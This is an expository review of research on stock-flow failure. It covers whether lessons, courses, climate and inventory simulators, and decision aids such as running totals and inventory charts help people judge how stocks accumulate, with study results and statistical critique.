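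If guided questions do work better, this may be because they give more relevant practice. The guided group practised drawing a path from a graph without numbers, as the test required. The running-total group practised arithmetic and had to work out on their own what it implied about the shape of the path. Some left the "why" questions blank. Others gave sensible answers but didn't apply them to the next set of graphs, much like the students in Cronin and colleagues' warm-up who could count the people in one store but couldn't identify the minute when another store was fullest.

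Both methods worked best when the net flow was constant. In the last problem, the inflow rose until it equaled a constant outflow, so the number of people fell more and more slowly. Only 43% of the guided group drew this correctly, compared with 25% of the running-total group and 19% of the untaught group. The test came immediately after the teaching and used mirror images of the practice graphs, so even the guided group's success is evidence of only modest transfer.

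Other attempts at training may have gone worse. *Learning How Accumulation Works*, a 2011 conference abstract, introduces a series of studies on how stock-flow failure persists despite several types of training. It gives no results, so it adds little to the evidence against teaching, but it does illustrate why the failure matters. Before the 2008 Olympics, the authorities in Beijing underestimated how long the city's pollution would take to clear. Air pollution is a stock, so it doesn't disappear as soon as its sources are shut off.

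### A course that helped with one problem out of three

A course gives students time to practise on many kinds of problems, so it should produce more transfer than a single lesson. Pala and Vennix tested this in 2005 with students on a 13-week introductory course in system dynamics. Each group did one of three problems at the start of the course and again at the end. The figures below are as Phuah reports them.

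| Problem | Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store: when it was fullest | 163 | 38% | 60% |
| Store: when it was emptiest | 163 | 27% | 45% |
| A manufacturing firm | 107 | 81% | 73% |
| Carbon dioxide if emissions stopped | 70 | 71% | 76% |
| Global temperature if emissions stopped | 70 | 31% | 24% |

The students improved by about 20 points on the store problem, more than students on a research methods course that didn't cover stocks and flows. But Pala and Vennix couldn't assign students to the courses at random, and the two groups differed in age and in other ways. As Sterman notes, the students also did the same problem twice, so they may have remembered it.

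The other results are more discouraging because, if seeing a problem before helps, scores on the manufacturing and climate problems should have risen even if the course taught nothing. Instead, manufacturing scores fell significantly, and climate scores didn't improve significantly. Manufacturing scores started at 81%, which left little room to improve, but this doesn't explain why they fell. The temperature question is harder because it involves two stocks, the carbon dioxide in the air and the heat that builds up as a result. Students who had learned to find where two lines cross on the store graph wouldn't necessarily know how to solve either problem.

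Sterman also describes two smaller comparisons. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute, 14 undergraduates near the end of a system dynamics course did better on the store problem than microeconomics students at the start of theirs, though still poorly. In a simulation where people had to balance populations of rabbits and foxes, 15 system dynamics students at Bergen succeeded about as often as 22 engineering students and 10 first-year students in Sweden. The groups were small and differed in many ways besides their training, so neither comparison is strong evidence of what a course can do.

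### Two MIT classes a year apart

Sterman tested his students on different problems before and after teaching them, so that memory of the first test would not affect the second. On the first day of the 2008 course, 255 students did the 30-minute store problem; 51% found when the store was fullest, and 38% found when it was emptiest. The class met twice a week for 80 minutes. Two sessions dealt entirely with stocks and flows, which students also read about in a textbook and practiced in one assignment, done in groups of three.

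In the ninth session, a week after the assignment was due, 167 of these students did Cronin and colleagues' drawing task, each with one of its eight patterns. Sterman hadn't announced either test and didn't grade them. He compared the 167 students with the 282 who had done the same drawing task on the first day of the 2007 course, before they learned anything about stocks and flows.

| Net flow | Wrong in 2007, before teaching | Wrong in 2008, after teaching | Wrong drawings that copied a flow, 2007 | Wrong drawings that copied a flow, 2008 |
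|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 21% | 15% | 47% | 33% |
| Changes in a straight line | 46% | 15% | 80% | 33% |
| Changes in a more complicated way | 64% | 41% | 70% | 62% |
| All patterns | 46% | 25% | 71% | 51% |

The biggest improvement was on patterns where the net flow changed linearly. For example, when the inflow started equal to the outflow and rose steadily, 56% of the 2007 students drew the wrong path, compared with 5% of the 2008 students. Results on the constant patterns changed little, perhaps because most students could already do them. Four in ten students still got the hardest patterns wrong after the course.

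Almost all of the improvement came from fewer students copying a flow. In 2007, 32.6% of all students drew a stock with the same shape as the inflow or net flow, and in 2008 only 12.7% did. The share who made some other mistake hardly changed, from 13.5% to 12%. This suggests that the course corrected the correlation heuristic in particular and didn't just make students more careful.

Students were not randomly assigned to the 2007 and 2008 classes, so the later class may have been better at these problems from the start. The two classes were similar in age, sex, education and work experience, and had the same instructor and room, but they took no common test at the beginning of the course. The nearest substitute is a comparison with an earlier MIT class on the store problem. The 2008 students scored about 7 points higher on both stock questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

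If the 2008 class really did have a 7-point head start over the 2007 class, that would explain a third of the 21-point fall in errors. The 95% interval for the fall is about 13 to 30 points, all more than the head start, so the course would still have helped.

Dropout doesn't explain the result either. Students who skipped the second test or left the course had done about as well on the first test as those who stayed. Many of them probably left because the course had more applicants than places.

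The comparison can't show which part of the course mattered. The 2008 students had also drawn diagrams of cause and effect, built models and discussed business cases, and they had other classes during those five weeks. Another class seems unlikely to have taught them about accumulation, since years of previous education hadn't. But there is no way to tell whether two sessions and one assignment would have been enough without the rest.

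The 2008 students also had a strong hint from the setting. They did the drawing in a room where they had been discussing stocks and flows for weeks, and they had seen a store problem on the first day. The 2007 students had to recognise the type of problem themselves. Sterman therefore leaves open whether his students would apply the rule in everyday life, without such hints.

Sterman thinks the remaining errors come from a lack of practice and that short workshops are unlikely to work. Phuah's results partly support him. Both studies included three of the same flow patterns. For the two with a constant net flow, Phuah's guided group made errors in 14% and 21% of drawings, and Sterman's students in 5% and 25%. For the third, in which the inflow rose to meet the outflow and the stock followed a curve, the error rates were 57% for Phuah's group and 23% for Sterman's. Phuah's Norwegian students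 had less mathematical training, which could explain this gap, but it could also arise if people learn the direction of a stock quickly and its shape slowly.

### A course with random admission

The strongest evidence for teaching comes from the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi, where 90 students applied for a course on modelling social systems. A computer picked 45 at random for the course, and the rest became the comparison group. Random selection removes the main weakness of Sterman's study, since the two groups should differ only by chance. Nearly all the students were studying engineering.

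Choudhary and colleagues first gave everyone the store problem. The groups did equally badly, with between 16% and 20% of each finding the minutes when the store was fullest and emptiest. The course then provided 42 hours of teaching over five months, including lectures, assignments, projects and lab sessions in which students built models. Both groups did four of the eight drawing patterns halfway through the course and the other four at the end.

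| Flows shown | When | Correct with the course | Correct without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both constant, more leaving than entering | Halfway | 69% | 58% |
| Both decline in parallel | Halfway | 64% | 44% |
| Inflow rises steadily until it meets the outflow | Halfway | 38% | 11% |
| Inflow starts level with the outflow and rises steadily | Halfway | 22% | 9% |
| Inflow falls steadily until it meets the outflow | End | 98% | 38% |
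| Inflow climbs to meet the outflow, then drops back | End | 82% | 27% |
| Inflow starts level with the outflow, peaks, then drops back | End | 76% | 16% |
| Inflow starts level with the outflow and rises in an S-shape | End | 62% | 13% |

Overall, the students on the course drew 64% of the paths correctly, compared with 27% for the others. Choudhary and colleagues analysed each student's eight drawings as if they came from eight different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is. But the conclusion holds even on the most cautious assumption, that a student's eight drawings contain no more information than one. The 95% interval for the difference would then run from about 18 to 56 percentage points.

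The course seems to have had most of its effect in the second half. Its students led the comparison group by 18 points halfway through (48% to 31%) and by 56 points at the end (79% to 23%). The end-of-course problems weren't easier, at least for the comparison group, who did worse on them. The late gain fits Sterman's view that people need a lot of practice. But each pattern appeared only once, so the course may also have suited the later patterns better than the earlier ones.

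The course made no significant difference to students' performance on the fourth pattern, probably because halfway through it they hadn't yet learned to turn a changing net flow into a curve. MIT students found this pattern very easy after their own course. Choudhary and colleagues suggest it was because the pattern was relatively easy, but that can't be right, since only 9% of the comparison group solved it.

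As at MIT, teaching mainly reduced copying. About 63% of the comparison group's drawings had the shape of a flow, compared with 21% of the course students' drawings (calculated from the error rates and the share of errors that copied a flow). Other mistakes were slightly more common among the course students, at 15% compared with 10%. The two courses, taught on different continents, therefore changed the kinds of mistakes people made in the same way, which makes it more likely that they taught the same thing.

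The comparison group knew they had been turned down for the course and may have had little reason to try hard. This could have widened the gap, but it probably doesn't account for most of it, because low effort should also have lowered their scores on the easiest pattern, where they came within 11 points of the other group.

### What people remember later

Neither Sterman nor Choudhary and colleagues tested students after the course had ended. Kainz and Ossimitz's students still did much better four weeks after their lesson than before it, but the study had no comparison group, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement was due to the lesson.

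Lungwitz, in *Conquering Stock Flow Failure* (2024), waited much longer. The teaching took only 20 minutes and had two versions. Both included a question to encourage analytical thinking, a worked example explaining the main principles, and hints on how to approach the first two problems. The fuller version also tried to motivate people and encouraged them to use a general problem-solving strategy, as in Roeder's earlier experiment. A comparison group answered a question about their favourite animal and did the problems without hints.

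After one to two months, 129 people took another test with four drawing problems and two sets of questions like those about the store. After two and a half years, 73 people took a test. Lungwitz compared the groups, adjusting for sex, mathematics grades, field of study, motivation and similar factors.

| Comparison with the untaught group | After 1–2 months | After 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter version, drawing problems | −0.03 (p = .71) | 0.08 (p = .53) |
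| Shorter version, question problems | −0.01 (p = .89) | −0.14 (p = .31) |
| Fuller version, drawing problems | 0.07 (p = .45) | 0.21 (p = .11) |
| Fuller version, question problems | 0.20 (p = .03) | 0.09 (p = .50) |

The numbers are standardised regression coefficients, which are positive when the taught group did better. Only the fuller version had a detectable advantage at the first follow-up, and only on the question problems. If the groups were about the same size, a coefficient of 0.20 means that the taught group scored 0.43 standard deviations higher on average. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary between people.) That would move someone from the middle of the untaught group to ahead of about two-thirds of it.

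This is weak evidence that the fuller lesson had a lasting benefit. Even if neither version had any effect, there would be roughly an 11% chance that at least one of the four comparisons at the first follow-up would have a p-value this low. It is also odd that a lesson in how stocks accumulate would help people find the minute when the stock was highest but not draw its path.

After two and a half years, neither version had a detectable advantage on either kind of problem, but the benefit may have persisted. For the fuller version, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations on the question problems and from −0.1 to 1.0 on the drawing problems. Both intervals include the advantage of 0.43 from the first follow-up. On the drawing problems, the estimated benefit was larger after two and a half years than after one or two months, though the difference could easily be due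 to chance.

Lungwitz's test after two and a half years had only about 24 people per group, so it can rule out only a very large lasting effect. It would almost certainly have detected a lasting gain as large as the one Phuah found immediately after the exercises, when the guided group scored about 1.5 standard deviations higher than the untaught group. To have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.43 standard deviations, Lungwitz would have needed roughly 65 to 85 people per group.

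Two other features of the experiment may have hidden some of the benefit. The comparison group also seems to have received feedback with explanations at the end of the first session, so its members probably learned something. People who came back for the later tests had done better in the first session than those who didn't, so the follow-ups included fewer of the people who most needed help.

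## Practice in simulators

A simulator, or microworld, is a computer model in which a person makes repeated decisions and sees their consequences. It gives people a chance to discover the accumulation rule for themselves instead of being told it in a lesson. In a climate simulator, players can see how their decisions play out over a century in a few minutes.

In the best-documented experiments, two rounds in a climate simulator cut one kind of error on a paper test by two-fifths to three-quarters, but a single round made almost no difference. Other studies suggest players learn more when they can explore freely first, start with a simple version or get an explanation. A good score in a simulator is weak evidence that the player understands it.

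### How practice could teach the rule

Suppose a player has to keep the carbon in the atmosphere at 800 billion tonnes. Emissions are 8 billion tonnes a year and absorption is 4 billion. A player who relies on the correlation heuristic leaves emissions at 8, expecting a level flow to produce a level stock. Five years later, the stock has reached 820 billion tonnes. The player cuts emissions to 6, expecting the stock to fall, but it rises to 830 over the next five years. It stops rising only when emissions are down to 4. After several wrong predictions, the player has a good reason to give up the heuristic.

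A simulator gives much better feedback than Cronin and colleagues gave the students who retried the store problem, because the player sees how the stock changed and not just that an answer was wrong.

To learn from a surprising result, players need to have predicted a different one, and nothing forces them to make a prediction. They can also do well by simply lowering emissions when there is too much carbon and raising them when there is too little. Someone who follows this rule can stay close to the target without noticing that the amount of carbon is steady only when emissions equal removals. The rule is useless on a paper test, where nothing responds to their choices, so researchers need to test players away from the simulator to find out whether they understand the principle.

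### A climate simulator and a paper test

Varun Dutt and Cleotilde Gonzalez did this in 2012 with the Dynamic Climate Change Simulator. The screen shows the atmosphere as a tank with a red line at the target level, next to a graph of the path that the carbon should follow. The player enters yearly emissions and absorption and presses a button, and the simulator moves forward several years. With five-year steps, the accumulation rule becomes:

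C(t + 5) = C(t) + 5 × (E − A)

Here C is the carbon in the atmosphere in billions of tonnes, and E and A are annual emissions and absorption. Players have to work out this relationship for themselves. In the usual problem, carbon rises from 765 billion tonnes in 2000 to 936 billion in 2100 and then levels off. Emissions therefore have to exceed absorption by an average of 1.71 billion tonnes a year, and the gap has to close by 2100.

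The paper test is like Newell and colleagues' climate task, except that people sketch absorption as well as emissions. Dutt and Gonzalez wanted to correct mistaken assumptions that lead people to favour waiting over acting on climate change, according to *Interactive Climate Change Simulator an Effective Learning Tool*, a summary by NAAEE, an association of environmental educators. One group did only the paper test, and NAAEE reports that the other also solved the same problem in the simulator.

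Kumar and Dutt (2018), in *Experience in a Climate Microworld*, report that the group that practised in the simulator made fewer errors on the paper task. But both tasks used the same problem, so people could have succeeded by drawing the flows that had just worked in the simulator.

Kumar and Dutt counted two kinds of error. They recorded the correlation heuristic when the correlation between a person's emissions and the carbon path was 0.8 or higher. They recorded a violation of mass balance when the flows didn't fit the path. For a rising path, this meant that emissions fell below absorption before the end, or that the two differed by more than 0.5 billion tonnes at the end.

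Mass balance is a better measure than the correlation heuristic, because a correct drawing can count as an example of the heuristic. Suppose emissions rise steadily from 8 to 10 billion tonnes a year over a century while absorption rises steadily from 4.6 to 10. The carbon correctly grows by about 170 billion tonnes and levels off as absorption catches up with emissions, but its correlation with emissions is still about 0.97.

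### New stories and new paths

In their first experiment, Kumar and Dutt tested whether practice would carry over to a different problem. They randomly divided 100 science and engineering students at the Indian Institute of Technology Mandi into four groups of 25. Two groups played two rounds in the simulator, while the other two played Tetris for about as long. Everyone then did two problems on paper.

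One simulator group practised with two stories, controlling blood glucose and room temperature in either order, with the stock following the same path both times. On paper, they got the temperature problem again and a climate problem with the same path. The other simulator group had the climate story in both rounds but practised two paths, one levelling off in 2100 and the other in 2070. On paper, they got the 2100 path again and a new one in which the carbon fell before levelling off.

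| Practice | Paper problem | Broke mass balance, Tetris | Broke mass balance, simulator | Correlation heuristic, Tetris | Correlation heuristic, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories | Temperature, practised | 92% | 20% | 96% | 24% |
| Two stories | Climate, new story | 88% | 24% | 92% | 44% |
| Two paths | Rising carbon, practised | 84% | 48% | 56% | 28% |
| Two paths | Falling carbon, new path | 76% | 40% | 76% | 32% |

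Practice reduced both errors on all four problems. The falling path is the best test of transfer, because copying the flows from either practice round would give the wrong answer. On that problem, violations of mass balance were 36 percentage points lower after practice (95% interval about 10 to 61 points). This is good evidence that some players learned more than a winning sequence of moves, although 40% still got the new problem wrong.

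The new story is a weaker test because players who recognised that the carbon followed the same path as the glucose and the temperature could reuse the shape of their earlier flows. That skill is useful, but it doesn't require knowing what to do when the path changes.

The experiment, with 25 students per group, was too small to establish Kumar and Dutt's conclusion that varying the story and varying the path are equally effective. On the rising climate problem, 24% of the students who had practised with different stories broke mass balance, compared with 48% of those who had practised with different paths. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 50 percentage points. If the difference is real, the simplest explanation is that the first group had practised that path twice and the second only once. Neither group repeated an identical problem, so the experiment did not test whether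 variety is better than repetition.

The results from the two Tetris groups are another reason to prefer mass balance as a measure. Both groups did the rising climate problem without practice, and their rates of mass-balance violations were almost the same, at 88% and 84%. But Kumar and Dutt recorded the correlation heuristic in 92% of one group and 56% of the other, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The groups' second problems differed, which may have influenced how some students drew their answers to the first.

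### One round of practice

The second experiment tested whether people learn more from a harder problem. Another 90 students played either one round with a smooth rising path, one round with a more complicated curve, or Tetris. All of them then did the paper problem with falling carbon.

Practice barely helped this time. The rate of mass-balance violations was 83% in both simulator groups and 90% in the Tetris group. Use of the correlation heuristic was 63% after the smooth path, 50% after the complicated one and 60% after Tetris. With the two simulator groups combined, the 95% interval for the reduction in mass-balance violations runs from −8 to 21 points, so this experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the first experiment's on the same problem.

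Kumar and Dutt suggest that the complicated curve overloaded people's working memory, but that can't explain why the smooth path didn't help either. They also suggest that one round may be too little practice.

The kind of practice may also matter. In the first experiment, the path that levelled off in 2070 required players to hold the carbon steady for 30 years, or six decisions in a row, which they could do only by making emissions equal absorption. On the smooth path in the second experiment, the carbon levelled off only at the end. Players may learn more about what keeps a stock steady by holding it steady than by only making it rise. Comparing one and two rounds of each path would separate these explanations.

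### The simulator as an aid during the test

In the third experiment, 30 students could use the simulator while they worked on the falling-carbon problem, and another 30 did the problem after playing Tetris. The simulator group could enter emissions and absorption for each decade, see the result within two seconds and restart as often as they liked.

Violations of mass balance fell from 90% to 43%, and use of the correlation heuristic fell from 60% to 30%. The aid helped far more than a single round of practice had with the same paper problem. But this experiment didn't test learning, because nobody had to solve a problem afterward without the simulator.

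Surprisingly, 43% still drew flows that didn't fit the path, even though they could have checked their answers. They used the simulator only three times on average, and those who used it more didn't make fewer errors. Perhaps people who were struggling tried more often, or some changed the numbers without working out why their last attempt had failed.

### Exploring before playing

Most simulators begin with written instructions, and then players make decisions that count. In *Simulator‐supported descriptions of complex dynamic problems*, Kopainsky and Sawicka (2011) tested whether people would do better if they could first explore the problem with a small interactive tool, which was added to the instructions for a well-tested task in managing a natural resource. The tool improved people's decisions and understanding, and measurements of mental effort suggested that it helped them use their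 effort more effectively.

*Simulation-enhanced descriptions of dynamic problems* (Sawicka and Kopainsky, 2008) reports an earlier pilot that shows why such a tool might be useful. Players managed a herd of reindeer that fed on lichen. The lichen was the stock, its growth was the inflow and grazing was the outflow. Growth depended on the amount of lichen, and peaked at 100 grams per square metre a year when there were 600 grams per square metre. The pasture started overgrazed, at 488 grams per square metre. Players had to reach the largest herd the pasture could support permanently, as quickly as possible.

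The best strategy is to remove every reindeer for a year, which lets the lichen grow to 584.5 grams. In the second year, a herd of 1,056 eats 84.5 grams, and the lichen still grows to 600 grams. From then on, 1,250 reindeer eat exactly the 100 grams that grow each year. Few people find this strategy on their first attempt, and many start by adding reindeer. Kopainsky and Saldarriaga (2012) explain in *Assessing understanding and learning about dynamic systems* that most people expect the amount of lichen to respond directly to the number of reindeer, and don't compare grazing with growth.

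In the pilot, eight students in Zurich first used a tool that showed how different herds would affect lichen on healthy, undergrazed and overgrazed pastures. Four then managed the herd well on their first attempt, and all eight did by their third. Sawicka and Kopainsky compared the students with people from earlier experiments, whose first attempts had gone much worse. But most of the eight were studying agricultural economics, and several said their coursework had helped, so the 2011 experiments are better evidence for the tool.

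Exploring a model may teach some relationships better than others. In *The effect of prior exploration as an instructional strategy in system dynamics* (2015), players tried to raise income per person in a developing country by investing in health, education and infrastructure. Some experimented with the model first, while others only studied equivalent material. Those who experimented achieved higher incomes and better understood how the country's debt accumulated. But they didn't better understand why the investments had to be balanced, which depends on more complicated relationships.

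### Guidance and gradual complexity

Kopainsky and Saldarriaga reviewed experiments on single-player simulators, mainly from 2000 to 2012, to find out which designs improve understanding. They concluded that showing players only the results of their decisions doesn't work well. Giving them a complete decision rule doesn't work well either, perhaps because they can follow it without knowing why it works. Hints about which information to use, and explanations of how the model's structure produces its behaviour, seem to work reasonably well.

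Two approaches had the best results. One is to have players practise on a simplified version of the simulator and gradually make it more complex. In Yasarcan's 2009 experiment with this approach, performance and understanding improved, and the analysis suggested that practice alone didn't account for the better performance. The other is to confront people with a contradiction in their own thinking and give them an analogy that helps resolve it.

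Explanations before play can also help. In an experiment by Größler and colleagues, students who heard a lecture on the model's structure understood it better after using the simulator, while students who got only written instructions showed no significant improvement. Live help had a more limited effect in an experiment by Jensen. People understood more when an experimenter explained things as they played, but not more than others could eventually learn through practice.

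These rankings are tentative because only a few studies support each one. Most of the studies also used different simulators, so a method may look better because researchers tried it on an easier problem. Even in the successful studies, players understood much less than experts.

O'Neill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from more recent work. They found that experimenting with a model isn't enough by itself, and that what people learn depends on features such as gradually increasing complexity, a visible model structure and guided debriefing. In a debriefing, players discuss why the system behaved as it did, which could help those who never compared the result with what they had expected.

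### Knowledge and motivation in World Climate

World Climate combines a climate simulator with a role-play of international climate negotiations. Players represent groups of countries and agree on emissions cuts, and the simulator shows what their agreement would achieve. If it falls short, they negotiate again.

In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 2,000 players in eight countries before and after the game. Afterwards, players knew more about climate change, felt more urgency and hope, and were keener to learn more and to act. Players whose sense of urgency grew also tended to become more willing to act, but the researchers found no such link for gains in knowledge.

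The game may therefore motivate people in some way other than teaching them about accumulation. Someone can leave determined to cut emissions but still believe that a small cut would stop carbon dioxide from rising. The surveys also had no comparison group and asked about intentions, so they can't show how much of the change the game caused or whether players later did anything differently.

A group can also reach agreement because some players give in, without everyone understanding how the system works. In their review, O'Neill and colleagues found no study that measured both how far a group's understanding converged and how well the group made decisions.

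### Understanding a stock and controlling one

Kopainsky and Saldarriaga conclude that performance in a simulator and understanding don't reliably predict each other. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker examined this relationship directly by having 79 business students in Germany manage a simulated inventory and then do five paper tasks on accumulation, including a version of the store problem. The students earned more money for doing better at the simulation or the paper tasks.

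In the game, the students ran production at a company that makes pump parts. The company started with 4,000 parts in stock and weekly orders for 1,000. Each week for 26 weeks, they decided how many parts to start making, and the parts reached the warehouse in the fourth week. Holding too many parts cost money, while running out caused customers to order less. The goal was to minimize total costs.

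The students averaged 49% on the paper tasks and did badly in the game. Simply starting production each week of as many parts as customers ordered would have cost €146,905, and 33 of the 72 students with usable results did worse. One of the best finished with costs of €5,050 by keeping production fairly steady, while a student with an average result spent €208,970 and kept making large changes until near the end.

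Students who understood accumulation better tended to have lower costs, with a correlation of −0.31. Differences in paper scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in costs. A player also has to allow for the production delay and customers' reactions, which are not part of the store problem.

When Strohhecker adjusted for intelligence and knowledge of economics, which he could do for 63 students, the standardised coefficient for this link fell from −0.28 to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. This could mean that intelligent students did better at both tasks and that understanding accumulation didn't help them in the game. But intelligence may help people manage inventory partly by helping them understand accumulation, in which case the adjusted coefficient would understate the benefit. Its 95% interval, about −0.37 to 0.18, is consistent with a moderate benefit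 or none.

Strohhecker didn't teach anyone the rule, so his experiment can't show whether people manage a stock better after learning it. Researchers could test this by giving a lesson on accumulation to some participants, chosen at random, and then having all of them play the inventory game.

### What researchers have measured

Only eight of the 32 studies in the review by O'Neill and colleagues measured decisions, and all eight had people use a ready-made model. Only three of the 32 involved both building a model and using an existing one, so there is little evidence on whether people learn more by building models, as Sterman's students did, or by using existing ones.

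One person classified the studies, checking each one twice, and another reader might have classified some differently. This probably wouldn't change the main findings, since the gaps are so large. The finding that few studies tested transfer or retention is less exact, because O'Neill and colleagues recorded what each study measured but not how long after the intervention. They say settling the question would require going through the studies again.

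Newer simulators use AI. In *SupplyNet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026), the user runs a company in a supply chain while language models play the managers of other companies and explain their decisions. Users can return to an earlier point, make a different choice and compare the two outcomes side by side. This could help them learn from the simulator, because they can see what difference a single decision made.

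Participants rated SupplyNet above a classic supply-chain simulation for both engagement and support for learning. But people can enjoy a simulator and feel that it helped them understand without being able to solve a new problem. Li and colleagues note that students might raise their profits by trial and error without knowing how much better they could have done. A test on an unfamiliar supply chain, without the AI managers' explanations, would be better evidence of learning.

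## Tools that show or calculate the stock

Lessons and simulators try to teach people to work out a stock for themselves. A decision aid is a tool that shows or calculates something the user would otherwise have to infer when making a judgement, so it can help people who never learn to work out a stock. For example, if a screen shows how many people are in a store, nobody looking at it needs to know the accumulation rule.

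With the right tool, people could answer most of the questions in the earlier experiments by reading off a number, so a high score would be weak evidence that they understand accumulation. It is more useful to test whether the tool improves their decisions. In experiments it often does, but the gains are modest, partly because some people ignore the tool and partly because it may not show the stock they are neglecting. A tool can also give a wrong answer, and a user who doesn't understand accumulation may not notice.

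### Running totals, forecasts and break-even times

The simplest aid is a running total. Suppose 50 people are in the store at the start of the 12-minute problem. Adding each minute's net flow gives the number inside:

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | 51 | 56 | 57 | 59 | 60 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 51 | 47 | 42 | 38 |

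The answers are now the highest and lowest numbers in the row. About half of the MIT students got them wrong when they saw only a line graph of the flows. Adding a line to that graph for the number of people inside would make the questions no harder than finding the peak of a flow, which nearly all of the students could do.

A running total covers only the past, while most decisions depend on what will happen next. A forecast shows the future stock under each option. Suppose a repair department has 100 jobs waiting and 12 more arrive every week. If the staff work overtime, they finish 14 a week. If they train instead, they finish 6 a week for four weeks and 16 a week after that.

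| Jobs waiting after | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 weeks | 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtime | 92 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Training | 124 | 100 | 60 | 20 |

The break-even time is when the option that starts slower catches up. After four weeks, training has left 32 more jobs waiting than overtime. It then clears two more jobs a week, so it catches up 16 weeks later, in week 20. The break-even time is easy to compare with a deadline, but the backlog and the total cost can break even at different times. If each waiting job costs the department money every week, training has cost more by week 20 because its backlog was larger until then. Training clears its whole backlog in week 35, but its total cost doesn't fall below that of overtime until week 39.

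A cause-and-effect diagram might use arrows to show that training speeds up repairs and that faster repairs shrink the backlog. This helps people see which actions are relevant, but the diagram doesn't calculate anything. Unless someone adds numbers, the user still has to judge how large each effect is and how long it takes.

### Clearer screens in simulated tasks

A better display of the results can improve decisions even if people don't learn more from it. In *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making*, Atkins, Wood and Rutgers (2002) had people control an inventory and showed them the results as graphs or tables. The graph group performed better, but the table group showed stronger signs of learning. Neither format made people faster. Participants' explanations showed that they knew what made the task complicated but couldn't deal with it effectively. These results favour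 graphs when people will always have the display, and perhaps tables when they will later have to manage without it.

Sengupta and Abdel-Hamid (1993), in *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments*, had participants manage simulated software projects to compare an on-screen aid with training. Those who could see graphs of the relevant variables over time, with a summary table, did best, followed by those who had an hour of training beforehand, then those who got only numerical reports of the results. Other experiments had less clear results, and a 1999 review, *In Search of Theories of Dynamic Decision Making*, described most of the evidence on interfaces as still controversial.

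Some of the disagreement concerns an economic game called STRATEGEM-2. The player orders capital, such as factories and machines, for an economy that starts with 500 units. A tenth of the capital wears out every two years, and new capital takes time to arrive. In year 4, demand from the rest of the economy rises from 450 units to 500 and stays there. The capital stock then has to grow to about 555 units, since 90% of 555 is about 500. Many players order far too much while they wait for deliveries, stop ordering when the capital arrives, and run short again as it wears out.

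Sterman argued in 1989 that players do badly because they misjudge delays and the effects of their own decisions. Others suspected that the game's screen presented information poorly. Bois's *Decision Support Within Complex Systems* describes two attempts to improve it. In 1990, Richardson and Rohrbaugh added figures for wear and for the shortfall in capital, but half of their players did better and half did worse, as one would expect if the change made no difference. In 2000, Howie, Sy, Ford and Vicente put all the information on a single screen. Their results were also mixed, though they concluded that presenting information better improves scores. Their players knew much less about the game than Sterman had assumed, before and after playing, so any improvement probably didn't come from a thorough understanding of the system.

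### A good rule that people didn't follow

Bois used Howie and colleagues' screen to test a stronger aid, a card with a formula for how much to order. Players had to double the capital wearing out, add half of any shortfall, and subtract the capital already on order. At the start of the game this gives 2 × 50 + 0 − 50 = 50 units, exactly enough to replace what wears out.

The game's score measures the average gap between the capital available and the capital needed, so lower is better. Someone who always followed the card would score 67, close to the best score of 19 that Sterman had calculated. The typical score across all groups, with and without the card, was about 550.

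Bois randomly assigned 150 students to play with or without the card, and with either the usual instructions or a new tutorial. The card improved scores by about 0.4 standard deviations (calculated from the published test statistics), a useful gain but a small part of the possible improvement. Bois saw some players throw the card away and others give up on the calculations partway through.

The card's benefit was about 0.6 standard deviations among players who fully agreed that they had done their best, and 0.1 among the rest. Bois concludes that low motivation can hide the value of an aid. But players answered this question after the game, and those who had done well may have been more willing to say they had tried hard. The difference between the two benefits is small enough to be due to chance. Bois also excluded 12 students with very poor scores, so the analysis can't show whether the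 card prevented the worst failures.

A tool that did the calculation would remove one reason for giving up. But many of Kumar and Dutt's students got a paper problem wrong even though they could check their answers in the simulator. People also need a reason to trust and use the result.

### Showing stocks along a supply chain

The best-tested aid of this kind is a chart of inventories. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) used a game in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order goods from the next in line. Orders and deliveries take several weeks. Small changes in what customers buy usually become large swings in orders further up the chain, a pattern called the bullwhip effect.

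Players order too much partly because they forget about goods on the way. Suppose a wholesaler wants 12 cases, has 8 and is waiting for 4. The wholesaler doesn't need to order more, but a player who looks only at the 8 in the warehouse orders 4 more, and may do so again next week. The goods on order are themselves a stock, which rises with each order and falls with each delivery.

In two experiments, each with 44 business students in 11 teams, players placed orders for 48 rounds. They knew that customers were equally likely to want any number of cases from 0 to 8. In the second experiment, the software also showed them a bar chart of all four inventories, including unfilled orders, and updated it every round. The table shows the variance of their orders, a measure of how much the orders swung.

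| Player | Without the chart | With the chart | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 6% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 9% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 58.0 | 36.4 | 37% |

The chart mainly helped the players furthest from the customer, probably because they could see a shortage developing down the chain before the orders reached them. But manufacturers' orders still had about five times the variance of customer demand.

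The chart didn't make players better at allowing for goods on order. A player who accounted correctly for both inventory and goods on order would order one case less for every extra case of either. Without the chart, players cut their next order by an average of 0.24 cases for each extra case in inventory, but by only 0.03 for each extra case on order. With the chart, the figures were 0.19 and 0.03.

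Croson and Donohue consider this surprising, since the stock was now fully visible. But the chart showed only what each player held or owed. It left out most of the goods a player was waiting for, which were either in transit or on orders that had not yet reached the supplier. Showing the total number of goods each player had on order would have addressed the mistake more directly.

The evidence that the chart helped overall was borderline. Croson and Donohue report a p-value of .028 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test gives .056. The calculation also treats all 88 players as independent, although the four players on a team respond to one another's orders.

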